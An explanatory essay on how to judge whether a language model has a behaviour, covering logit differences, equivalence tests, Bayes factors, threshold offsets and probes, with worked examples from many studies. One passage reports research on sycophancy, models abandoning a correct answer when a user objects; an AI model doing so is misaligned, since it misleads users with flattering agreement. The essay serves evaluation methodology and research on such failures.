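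In the bottom left cell, a histogram of the logit differences usually distinguishes a weak behaviour from an effect produced by a few prompts. If the values are widely scattered around a positive mean, such as 0.5 with a spread of 2, the behaviour is weak. If one prompt in ten produces the whole effect, the researcher needs more prompts of that kind to tell whether the model has a narrower behaviour or that prompt is a fluke.

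A model without the behaviour would fall in the bottom right cell, but so could a model with a weak behaviour if the researcher tested only a few prompts. A model could also fall there if two behaviours cancel out, for instance if it follows the right rule on one sentence pattern and the opposite rule on another. Splitting the results by pattern would reveal this.

### Learning curves without a cut-off

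Tigges and colleagues measured four behaviours at many points in the training of the Pythia models, which have from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and plotted the scores without setting a threshold between present and absent. The behaviours were choosing the right name, choosing a pronoun that fits a person's name, completing a range of years, and matching a verb to its subject.

All the models except the smallest tended to reach the same level by the end of training, but larger models did not always learn faster. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the curves of the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models looked more like that of the 160 million parameter model. The 2.8 billion parameter model also lost some of its preference for the right pronoun after learning the task, and the smallest model got worse at matching verbs towards the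 end of training. A table showing when each model passed a threshold would have left out these declines if the scores stayed above the threshold.

But the curves cannot show whether a behaviour arose gradually or abruptly within a short period. After the first 1,000 training steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The heads that copy the right name appear between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, an interval with only about four checkpoints. A change that took 100 million tokens could therefore look the same as one that took 2 billion.

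Tigges and colleagues also needed a threshold when they studied the model's internals. They defined the circuit at each checkpoint as the smallest one that achieves at least 80% of the full model's performance. When that performance is close to zero, a circuit can meet the condition by accident, which helps explain why they discounted circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance. They gave no number for "poor", so readers have to decide where the meaningful part of the curve begins.

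### Signs and margins in the animacy study

A study from July 2026 shows how much the choice of continuous measure matters. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell from a verb if a person or a thing should come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer. "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. Since many nouns would fit, the researchers took the average logit of about 450 nouns for people and subtracted the average logit of about 450 nouns for things. (They used slightly fewer for some models.)

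They compared this measure with two others. One used only the highest-scoring nouns in each set, because nouns that make no sense in the sentence might dilute the average. The other was the average probability of the people nouns minus that of the thing nouns. For each measure they checked whether the scores had the right sign and how much the two kinds of sentence differed. They chose the full average logit difference because it covers every noun in both sets and was stable across models, whereas the probability measure confined the values to a narrow range. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average over 450 nouns cannot exceed about 0.002, and a difference of only 0.001 would be about half the largest value possible.

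Punzo and colleagues then counted a pair of sentences as a success if the score was above zero for the sentence that calls for a person and below zero for the one that calls for a thing. GPT-2 small succeeded on 49.5% of 9,532 pairs, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 49.7%, Google's Gemma 3 4B on 45.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B on 45.1%. The researchers put chance at 25%, because both signs have to be right.

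The 25% chance level is probably too high, because it assumes that the scores on the two sentences vary independently. A model that ignored the verb would give both sentences the same score and could never pass. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the models use the verb than a comparison with 25% suggests.

The sign rule may also fail pairs on which the model responds strongly. Punzo and colleagues define the margin as the score on the first sentence minus the score on the second. Scores of +3 and +0.5 give a margin of 2.5, but the pair fails because the second score is not below zero. Scores of +0.1 and −0.1 pass with a margin of only 0.2. A model with the first pair of scores reacts much more to the verb but has a constant bias towards people.

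The researchers also filtered by margin, drawing the 500 pairs for each circuit search from those with a margin above 0.5. This excluded very few pairs that had passed the sign rule (21 of 4,721 for GPT-2 small). The sign rule accounted for nearly all of the selection, removing about half of the original pairs. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not explain the models' failures or estimate how common the mechanism is across the full dataset. The pass rate alone is not enough to determine whether a model ignored the verb in the failed pairs or merely had a constant lean.

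### Units, zero points and verdicts

The mean logit difference is hard to compare across models. A given value always means the same odds, but two models can rank the answers equally well and differ in confidence. Doubling every logit in a model would double its mean logit difference without changing the rank of any answer or the accuracy, so a mean of 3 in one model and 1.5 in another doesn't show that the first is better at the task. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation removes this problem, because both would double. The result still depends on the prompts, since a more uniform set has a smaller spread. Degrees are easiest to interpret when researchers compare the same model under different conditions, or different models on the same prompts with the spread reported alongside the mean.

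Zero is also a neutral point only if each answer is right equally often across the prompts. Suppose a model favours "Mary" over "John" by 2 logits whatever the prompt. If Mary is the right answer on 70% of the prompts, the mean logit difference is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 and accuracy is 70%, so the model seems to have a behaviour it lacks. If Mary and John are right equally often, the mean is 0 and accuracy is 50%, as they should be. Such a bias also distorts other scoring rules.

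Supporters of accuracy can also argue that some tasks are all or nothing. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, however close the model came. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a metric is continuous matters less than what a score means for mastery of the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a binary metric but rises steadily under a finer one. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. Accuracy is the better metric if the researcher needs correct sums, but the finer score is better for finding the beginnings of the mechanism that adds the digits.

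Finally, a researcher who wants to use a prompt set as a control still has to decide whether the behaviour is absent from it, and a mean logit difference of 0.3 doesn't settle that. The table of four cells needs cutoffs too, and "near zero" is as open to dispute as a 70% pass mark unless the researcher says in advance how small an effect must be to count as absent.

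## The view that absence must be shown against a stated margin

In statistics, the equivalence margin is the size below which an effect is too small to matter. A low score doesn't justify calling the behaviour absent until a researcher has shown that the true effect lies inside this margin.

The case for this rule is that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it, as Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for biologists. The test measures how surprising the data would be if the true effect were zero. Unsurprising data aren't evidence that it is zero, because a small effect or a noisy measurement would also produce them.

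Suppose a researcher tests a model on ten prompts to show that a behaviour is absent from a control set. Unless the behaviour is strong, the result will probably be non-significant whether or not the model has it, and using only five prompts would make that even more likely. A finding of absence is only useful if the test had a reasonable chance of detecting the behaviour, which a test this small usually doesn't.

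The slogan for this point is the title of a 1995 paper by Altman and Bland, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The reason, given in *Statistical significance and its critics*, is that a test may have low power. The remedy is older and comes from pharmacology. In 1987 Schuirmann compared ways of judging whether two versions of a drug have the same average bioavailability (how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream). The two amounts will never be identical, so the useful question is whether they are close enough. Lakens explained the method to psychologists in *Equivalence Tests* (2017) and supplied a spreadsheet and software for it.

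### Two one-sided tests

The method has three steps, in which d is the mean logit difference over the prompts, SE is its standard error and m is the equivalence margin.

1. Choose m before seeing the results.
2. Compute the 90% confidence interval, which runs from d − 1.645 × SE to d + 1.645 × SE.
3. Declare the behaviour absent only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

The name "two one-sided tests" comes from the reasoning behind the third step. One test asks whether the data rule out a true mean of +m or more, and the other asks whether they rule out a true mean of −m or less. At the 5% level they do so if

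(m − d)/SE > 1.645 and (d + m)/SE > 1.645

Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test puts its 5% in one tail. The overall error rate stays at 5%, since the true mean can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once. If the model really has a preference as large as the margin, the researcher will therefore declare it absent at most 5% of the time. An ordinary significance test limits how often researchers find effects that don't exist, whereas this one limits false absences. (With few prompts, a slightly larger number from the t distribution replaces 1.645.)

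A study might set a margin of ±0.3 logits. At the edge of this margin, the odds are 1.35 to 1 for the right answer, and two-way accuracy is 56% if the logit differences have a spread of 2. If the study finds a mean of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.12, the 90% interval is −0.15 to 0.25. This lies inside the margin, so the behaviour is absent by this standard. With a standard error of 0.30, the interval would be −0.44 to 0.54. The true mean could then be zero or well outside the margin, so the result would be inconclusive.

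An ordinary significance test detects no effect in either measurement. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no effect, is 0.68 for the precise measurement and 0.87 for the imprecise one. Anyone who read a high p-value as support for absence would therefore treat the imprecise measurement as the stronger evidence.

The two kinds of test can also disagree in the other direction:

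| Mean | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test at 5% | Verdict with a margin of ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.15 to 0.25 | No effect found | Absent |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.44 to 0.54 | No effect found | Undetermined |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.23 | Effect found | Absent |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.65 | Effect found | Undetermined |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.44 to 0.76 | Effect found | Weak or present |

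In the third row, the model almost certainly favours the right answer, but by less than the researcher cares about. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, describes such effects as "simply too small to care about".

Some studies need only one of the two tests. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of an earlier brain-stimulation study, tested only for negative effects because the earlier effect was negative. Running both tests is usually safer for a language model. A mean of −0.8 is a consistent preference for the wrong answer, and a researcher who checked only the upper end of the margin would call the preference absent.

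### Reporting a bound instead of choosing a margin

A researcher who has no agreed margin can instead report the smallest margin that the data would pass, which is the absolute value of the mean plus 1.645 standard errors. This is 0.25 for the first row of the table and 0.54 for the second.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this approach to test whether language models can detect alterations to their internal activations. Ferrara gave a model a benchmark question, altered its activations at one layer and asked whether anything in its computation had changed. Matched sham runs used the same questions without altering the activations. The score is the probability that the report from an altered run indicates a change more strongly than the report from its sham run, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50%.

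In the largest set of runs, 11,216 pairs from two models with about 7 billion parameters each, the score was about 50.07%. A significance test would have found an effect, because the confidence interval for the models' ability to tell the two kinds of run apart narrowly excluded zero. Ferrara argues that with so many pairs, even an effect far too small to matter will make the interval exclude zero. The equivalence calculation showed that the advantage over guessing was below 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, and below 0.15 points at a much stricter level (p < 0.0001). The data could not exclude an advantage of 0.10 points.

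Someone still has to decide whether 0.11 points matter, although Ferrara says this method takes the choice of margin out of the researcher's hands. Ferrara argues that an advantage of a tenth of a point would correctly order only one more pair in every thousand, which is too little for any monitoring scheme to use. This is convincing because the bound is so far below any useful level, whereas a bound of 5 points would have started a dispute.

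The bound also covers only two of the eight models in the study. In the runs that included all eight, the other six had between 10 and 88 complete pairs each. Mistral-7B, one of the two well-measured models, scored 52.7% on 74 pairs in those runs and 50.1% on 3,646 pairs in the larger set, so the small samples could easily mislead in either direction. For models with only 10 or 12 pairs, it is more accurate to call the behaviour undetermined than absent.

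Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied why a new version of a judge model, a language model that grades other work, scores research proposals differently from the old one. To test whether a difference in knowledge explained this, they gave both versions the same short list of facts about each proposal. Over 128 proposals, this narrowed the gap between the versions by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158. The data exclude an effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more.

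Zhang and Yang call this figure an "exclusion bound" because they calculated it from the data instead of deciding beforehand which effects would matter. They claim only that the data rule out effects of at least that size, which is weaker than declaring equivalence. Any dataset, however poor, yields some bound, so a result can never fail this version of the test. They give a bound even for an effect that probably exists. In an exploratory analysis, a note describing a proposal's defects changed the gap by 0.214 standard deviations more than a placebo note did. The 95% interval, from 0.059 to 0.368, excludes zero, but the calculation still produces a bound of 0.344.

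Zhang and Yang then tried to replicate this effect on 33 proposals with a third pair of judges. The estimate was −0.082, and they call the result null in the main text. But the exclusion bound was 0.427, twice the size of the original effect, so the replication could not rule that effect out. Their appendix correctly says that readers should treat the result as inconclusive.

### Confirmed and unresolved nulls

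Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, stated a margin in advance. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to abandon a right answer when the user objects. The SycEval benchmark measures it with a scripted objection that ends with an instruction to answer concisely. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction, unchanged, into the original question and compared how often each model adopted the answer the user had in mind.

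On Llama-3.1-8B the move lowered this rate by 5.1 percentage points. On Qwen3-4B it raised the rate by 0.7 points over 196 questions, with an ordinary p-value of 0.49. Gupta and colleagues had a rule never to report a null from a high p-value alone, so they tested whether the effect fell within a margin of ±4.5 points. It passed with a p-value of 0.0415, and they call it their one confirmed null.

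The paper treats a multiple-choice version of the experiment differently. There, the rate for a compressed copy of Qwen3-4B changed by −7.8 points on 36 questions, but the data could only support a bound of ±15.2 points, so the paper labels the result "unresolved, not confirmed null". The label is sensible, particularly because the paper gives two p-values for the comparison, 0.10 and 0.017, and the second would count as significant.

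The confirmed null is narrow. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, a p-value of 0.0415 implies a 90% interval from about −2.9 to 4.3 points, so the result would have been undetermined with a margin of ±4. The margin is also almost as large as the effect on Llama that Gupta and colleagues treat as real. When the user's objection named a specific answer, the same move changed Qwen3-4B's rate by −4.8 points. That estimate is not statistically significant, but it lies outside the margin, so the evidence for a null covers only objections that don't name an answer.

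Gupta and colleagues also report Bayes factors, the main alternative to equivalence tests. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

Bayes factor for the null = p(data, if there is no effect) / p(data, if there is an effect)

A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. By a common convention, values above 3 count as moderate evidence for the null and values above 10 as strong evidence. The confirmed null had a Bayes factor of 11.89. Two other candidates tested whether naming an answer still matters when the objection already names one. Their Bayes factors were 2.64 (39 questions) and 3.95 (28 questions). Gupta and colleagues call the first inconclusive and say that the second favours the null. Bayes factors are also useful for comparing null results. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* computed them for 43 null results from one year of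 the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that the evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied widely.

A Bayes factor also depends on an assumption about size, because "there is an effect" predicts nothing until the researcher says how large the effect might be. Suppose that, if the behaviour exists, its true mean has a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation t. Then

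Bayes factor for the null = √((SE² + t²)/SE²) × exp(−(d²/2) × (1/SE² − 1/(SE² + t²)))

For the two studies with a mean of 0.05 this gives:

| Assumed t, in logits | Standard error 0.12 | Standard error 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 23 | 9.9 |

A researcher who expected very large effects, of around 3 logits, would find close to strong evidence for the null in the imprecise study, although its data are compatible with a preference of 0.5 logits. This is because a mean of 0.05 is less probable under that expectation than under the null. Halsey explains that Bayes factors address whether there is any effect at all, while equivalence tests address whether there is a meaningful one. For language models the second question is usually better, because a trained network's average preference over a set of prompts is very unlikely to be exactly zero, and *Making 'null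 effects' informative* notes that no statistical procedure could confirm that it was.

### Who decides what is too small

The obvious objection to equivalence tests is that the margin is a judgement, and a generous one makes it too easy to declare a behaviour absent. With a margin of ±1.5 logits and enough prompts, a researcher could declare name selection absent from GPT-2 small on the prompts that repeat the right name, even though the mean there is 1.23 logits and the model picks the right name about three times in four.

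Recent studies show that the choice of margin affects both whether a test finds equivalence and what that finding rules out. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five versions of a language model in pairs. With a margin of 0.02 in the models' prediction loss, five of the ten pairs were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03 all ten were. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero, but the ratings counted as equivalent because the whole interval was within the margin of 0.25. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points, which was also its threshold for counting an effect as real. It acknowledges that its finding of equivalence is therefore compatible with an effect of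 that size.

Some margins have little justification. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) set its margin at 10 percentage points and reports that its archived materials contain no justification based on deployment costs or power. Neither of the comparisons it tested passed. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study across 43 countries, looked for a substantive basis for a margin, found none and used a conventional small effect instead.

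Defenders of equivalence tests accept that choosing a margin requires judgement, but reply that every claim of absence does too. A study that reports "no effect" from a high p-value has in effect chosen a margin as wide as its confidence interval, but readers can't see it. With a stated margin and a published interval, a reader who thinks 0.3 logits is too generous can apply 0.2 instead. In practice, the usual alternative is to state no margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance, and five reported too little information to be assessed numerically.

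Researchers can also justify the margin they choose. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), which concerns simulations of human responses, says the margin should depend on how the result will be used. In medicine, for example, patients with back pain report feeling "slightly better" when their score on a 100-millimetre pain scale changes by about 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference between treatments can count as too small to matter. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points because its two groups of models differed by 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. The margin in the brain-stimulation study was the effect size that the original experiment had only a 33% chance of detecting, because that experiment was too small to reliably detect anything smaller.

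Interpretability researchers have begun to set margins too. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared simple and more complex probes across ten models and set its margin at twice the tolerance it allowed for differences among a model's top three layers. A margin like this reflects how finely the study can distinguish results, not how much a difference would matter.

The margin for a control set is easier to choose because it can be based on the set's intended use. If researchers subtract the control's logit difference from that of the main prompts, an unnoticed preference of 0.3 in the control would reduce a measured effect of 3.56 by 8%. Researchers who can tolerate an error of 10% could accept a margin of ±0.3. If the mean effect were 0.6, the same preference would halve it, and the margin would have to be much tighter. The margin should also be specific to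 the model, since logit differences are larger in some models than in others.

A harder objection is that "too small to matter" depends on what one is trying to learn. A preference of 0.15 logits has no practical consequence for someone who uses the model. But someone studying how a behaviour develops might want to find it, because it could be the first trace of a mechanism that later becomes strong, and under the equivalence test it would count as absent. They can choose a tighter margin, although by Singh's calculation halving the margin quadruples the number of test items needed. It also helps to state the margin in the verdict, since "smaller than 0.3 logits on these prompts" is harder to misread than "absent".

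### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval allows for chance variation in which prompts a study used, but not for choices about scoring, which can matter more. In Ferrara's experiment, models sometimes gave answers that the scoring program could not read, and they did so more often after a real alteration than after a sham one. Ferrara left out the pairs with unreadable answers. Counting them instead as showing no sign of a change moved the estimate from slightly above chance to clearly below it, a shift 32 times the size of the original estimate. Ferrara concludes that neither estimate is evidence that the models can detect the alteration, which seems right, but the bound of 0.11 points holds only if those pairs are left out.

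A faulty measurement can also pass an equivalence test. If a bug gave every prompt a logit difference of zero, the interval would have no width and would fit inside any margin. A researcher who relies on an equivalence test therefore needs to show that the same procedure detects the behaviour when it is present. Ferrara did this by training a copy of one model to report alterations. The copy correctly identified all 100 runs with alterations it had not seen in training and all 100 sham runs. The two well-measured models did not have this training, and their reports contained almost no sign of the alteration, but a simple probe on their activations detected it with 96% and 75% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%.

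In every readable run of the eight-model comparison, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, answered that nothing had changed. But when Ferrara also asked how confident it was, its confidence averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of run with a score of 65%. A study that recorded only the yes-or-no answer would have missed this difference, much as accuracy can miss a change that the logit difference shows.

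An average can also lie close to zero because opposite effects cancel. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* notes that a zero average can conceal real responses in individuals or subgroups. Singh made 1,707 comparisons between models on the same test items. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right. A researcher who ran an equivalence test on accuracy alone could have declared those models interchangeable. For a behaviour such as choosing the right name, researchers can reduce this risk by testing each sentence pattern against the margin separately.

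## The view that a failed test does not show a missing ability

An equivalence test can establish that a model's score is close to chance, but not why. On the most cautious view, researchers can't infer from a failed test that the model lacks the ability, because every test also measures other things. A model that has the ability can still fail if it misreads the prompt format, doesn't answer in a way researchers can score (such as by writing "yes" or "no"), or has a poorly set decision threshold, which is the amount of evidence at which its answer switches from "no" to "yes".

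Once researchers have ruled out shortcuts, a high score therefore shows that everything the test requires is working, including the ability, while a low score shows only that something failed. Suppose a model can solve 90% of a set of open-ended problems, but understands the instructions on only 70% of them and gives a readable answer on only 70%. If these failures are independent, it scores 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%. A researcher who sees only the score can't distinguish this model from one that understands every instruction, always answers readably and can solve 44% of the problems.

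### Task demands

The argument is familiar from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months cannot yet talk, but they can look towards an object when someone names it, so a test that required speech would miss their knowledge of the word. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied the idea to language models. Hu and Frank distinguish demands from difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the sums harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

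Hu and Frank tested four abilities, each with a more demanding and a less demanding method. In the more demanding grammar test, they showed the model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked it to answer 1 or 2. In the less demanding one, they checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For word prediction, they either asked the model which word was most likely to come next or measured the probability it gave the right word. For analogies and trick questions, they compared free answers with a choice between fixed options.

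They ran these tests on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The demanding methods generally gave lower scores, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. This relation was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, though only just for grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. In the Pythia models, however, the gap hardly changed with size. In checkpoints of another model, OLMo 7B, the less demanding methods revealed abilities earlier in training.

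A demanding test can therefore overstate the model size at which an ability first appears. The evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Hu and Frank used a single wording for each demanding prompt on grammar and word prediction, and left out models as small as GPT-2 because they performed too poorly. Interpretability researchers often study models of that size, so the problem may be worse in their work, but this study can't confirm it.

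### A model that answers YES to everything

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a model whose decision threshold had failed almost completely. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, to answer YES if a conclusion followed from a list of premises and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

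Villuri and colleagues then examined the logit difference z(YES) − z(NO), which they call the margin. The margin was positive on every item, so the model always answered YES. But the margin was usually larger when the conclusion was valid.

They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen valid item has a larger margin than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the margin carries no information about which item is valid, and an AUC of 1 means every valid item ranks above every invalid one. The model's AUC was 0.887.

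A model can have a high AUC with only 50% accuracy. Suppose three valid items have margins of 6, 5 and 3, and three invalid items have margins of 4, 2 and 1. The valid item has the larger margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES to every item and is right on three. Subtracting 3.5 from every margin gives 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5 for the valid items and 0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 for the invalid ones. The model would now be right on four of the six. The AUC is still 0.89, because subtracting the same number from two margins can't change which is larger.

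The same holds for larger sets. Assume that the margins of valid and invalid items have normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, that their means are D × s apart, and that the midpoint between the means is b × s above zero. Then

AUC = Φ(D/√2)

accuracy = ½ × [Φ(D/2 + b) + Φ(D/2 − b)]

The offset b affects the accuracy but not the AUC. Villuri and colleagues report a D of 1.72, for which the first formula gives an AUC of 0.888, almost exactly what they measured. The table shows how accuracy changes with the offset for this D. It gives the offset in the unit Villuri and colleagues use, the standard deviation of all the margins taken together, which equals 1.32s here.

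| Offset | Share of YES answers | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 81% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 83% | 65% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 98% | 52% | 0.89 |
| 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 0.89 |

The measured offset was 4.6. Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, answer labels and option order across five models. In the 90 combinations tested, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance when the offset exceeded about 2.

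They corrected the offset by subtracting a single number from every margin. They chose the number using items from 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining structure, and repeated this until each structure had served as the test. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, the most that the formula allows for this D. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well without using the right answers, although it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. The correction is specific to a prompt. When they applied it to a wording with a very different offset, accuracy was only 63% to 75%.

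Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.9%. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01, while the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore seem to have moved the threshold without teaching the model much logic.

Larger models failed in other ways. Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% when it answered freely, below the 4B model's 93.2%, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin and fitting a threshold gave 94.2%. Villuri and colleagues also tried replacing YES and NO in the prompt with the letters B and A. With one order of the options, the 4B model's AUC fell to 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse, and moving the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking.

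Reporting the mean logit difference between the right and wrong answers would have given a researcher a warning. With equal numbers of valid and invalid items, the offset cancels and the mean is D/2, or 0.86s. But on individual items the difference averages about +6.9s when YES is right and −5.2s when NO is right. If the researcher tested 50 items and treated these swings as random noise, the standard error would be about 0.87s, about as large as the mean. Computing the error within each group reduces it to 0.14s.

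The model may be partly ranking conclusions by how plausible they sound. Villuri and colleagues trained probes on its activations and found that a probe could often identify valid conclusions without the premises in the prompt (AUC 0.817, against 0.962 with them). For negated conclusions, the AUC without premises was 0.933. When the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them, so the model does use the premises to some extent. But 527 of the 600 single-edit conclusions in the main test were simple reversals such as negations, so the margin's AUC of 0.887 may overstate the model's logical ability. The offset would explain the constant YES in either case.

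### Three explanations for a score at chance

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and a probe together to work out why a model answers at chance:

| AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Explanation | What would improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Wrong threshold | Moving the threshold |
| Near 0.5 | High | Information in the activations that the output doesn't express | Access to the activations |
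| Low | Low | No sign of the ability | None of these |

On the logic task, the wrong threshold explains most of the failure. For the 0.6B model, the probe's AUC was 0.964, only 0.076 higher than the margin's. For the 8B model, the gap was 0.008. A researcher who compared the probe only with the model's answers would have concluded that the small model had a lot of hidden knowledge, when most of that knowledge was already visible in the output logits.

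Villuri and colleagues also tested whether their method can show that an ability is absent. They gave the 0.6B model a task in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model had to say whether a proposed final position was correct. The wrong positions were the correct answers to other items, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. The model again answered YES every time. For paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. For four to six moves, it was 0.538 and 0.581, which they count as absence.

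That verdict is too strong. The probe had 1,600 trials, and if these were independent and evenly split, guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.014. The score of 0.581 is more than five standard errors above that, so the activations probably contain a weak trace of the answer on longer paths. Declaring the answer absent would have required an equivalence margin for the AUC.

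### Two facts that models could not combine

Even when the format, answer channel and threshold all seem sound, researchers can draw too broad a conclusion from a failed test. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models fictional facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. Answering takes two steps, or hops, and the researchers tested whether models could take both without writing down the intermediate name.

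Training gave the models many examples of the format. The dataset contained 693 pairs of facts, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 of the pairs, training included the combined question and its answer as well as the separate facts. The test used the other 243, for which the models had learned only the separate facts. For models with public weights, the researchers also restricted the output to possible answers.

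All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could often combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance. The researchers also measured the loss on two of the models and found that the right answers were no more probable than answers shuffled at random between questions. This is much stronger evidence than low accuracy, because a model that gave the right answer even slightly more probability would have had a lower loss.

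The first version of the paper, posted in November 2024, concluded that language models lack a general capability for this kind of reasoning. But it already reported that Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer immediately if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt.

Balesni and colleagues later retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* and added an experiment in which only one of the two facts is fictional. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on the model already knowing who created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts, the model correctly answered about 20% of the questions that combined the two facts without writing out its steps, and its loss was well below chance level. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so 20% is roughly a third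 of what it could have achieved.

The revised claim is that models can combine two facts they learned separately, as long as they learned one of them naturally in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Models still fail to combine two fictional facts learned separately, and Balesni and colleagues don't know why the two cases differ. They had also tried to make the model store the fictional facts in a suitable order across its layers, and to train its activations to represent the intermediate name. Despite considerable effort, neither attempt revealed the ability that appeared when they changed the facts.

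Defenders of a verdict of absence can reply that the original finding was correct for the pairs of fictional facts the researchers tested, and that the mistake was to generalise from these to two-step reasoning as a whole. This is a good reply, but it means researchers must describe what is absent very narrowly.

In one variation, the researchers placed facts about ten other groups of people between the two relevant facts in a training document. Llama's accuracy fell to chance, but its loss stayed better than chance. The researchers were right to measure the loss, because on accuracy alone this would have looked like the same complete failure as when the facts were in separate documents.

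### Answers that only a probe can read

In some studies, a probe recovers the right answer even though the model gives the wrong one. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked models about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 yes-or-no questions, eight models scored between 35% and 52.5%. A linear probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time in every model. Ding and Zhang had trained the probe and chosen its layer on questions that agree with common sense, and changed neither for the test.

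They interpret the wrong answers as a return to common sense, and argue that a model couldn't get these scores by giving the same answer every time. But "yes" was right on 47.5% of the questions, so a model that always said "yes" would score 47.5% and one that always said "no" would score 52.5%. Both scores are within the reported range, and the DeepSeek model scored exactly 47.5%. Some of the gap between the probe and the answers could therefore come from a threshold offset like the one in Qwen3-0.6B. Comparing the probe with the AUC of the yes-or-no margin would show how much.

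*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looks only at trials where the model chose the wrong answer. In one condition with about 50 candidates, a probe still identified the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds a similar gap during training. Pythia-6.9B's activations distinguished singular from plural subjects early on, before its output did.

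### Information that the model never uses

When a probe succeeds, researchers may credit the model with an ability that the probe itself learned during training. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so they normally contain much of the prompt's information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve all the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

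Tigges and colleagues cautioned that a model may not use the information that a probe reads. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who showed that probes can accurately read properties a model doesn't need for its task. It also cites Elazar and colleagues, who tested whether a model uses information by removing it from the activations and measuring whether the model's behaviour changed.

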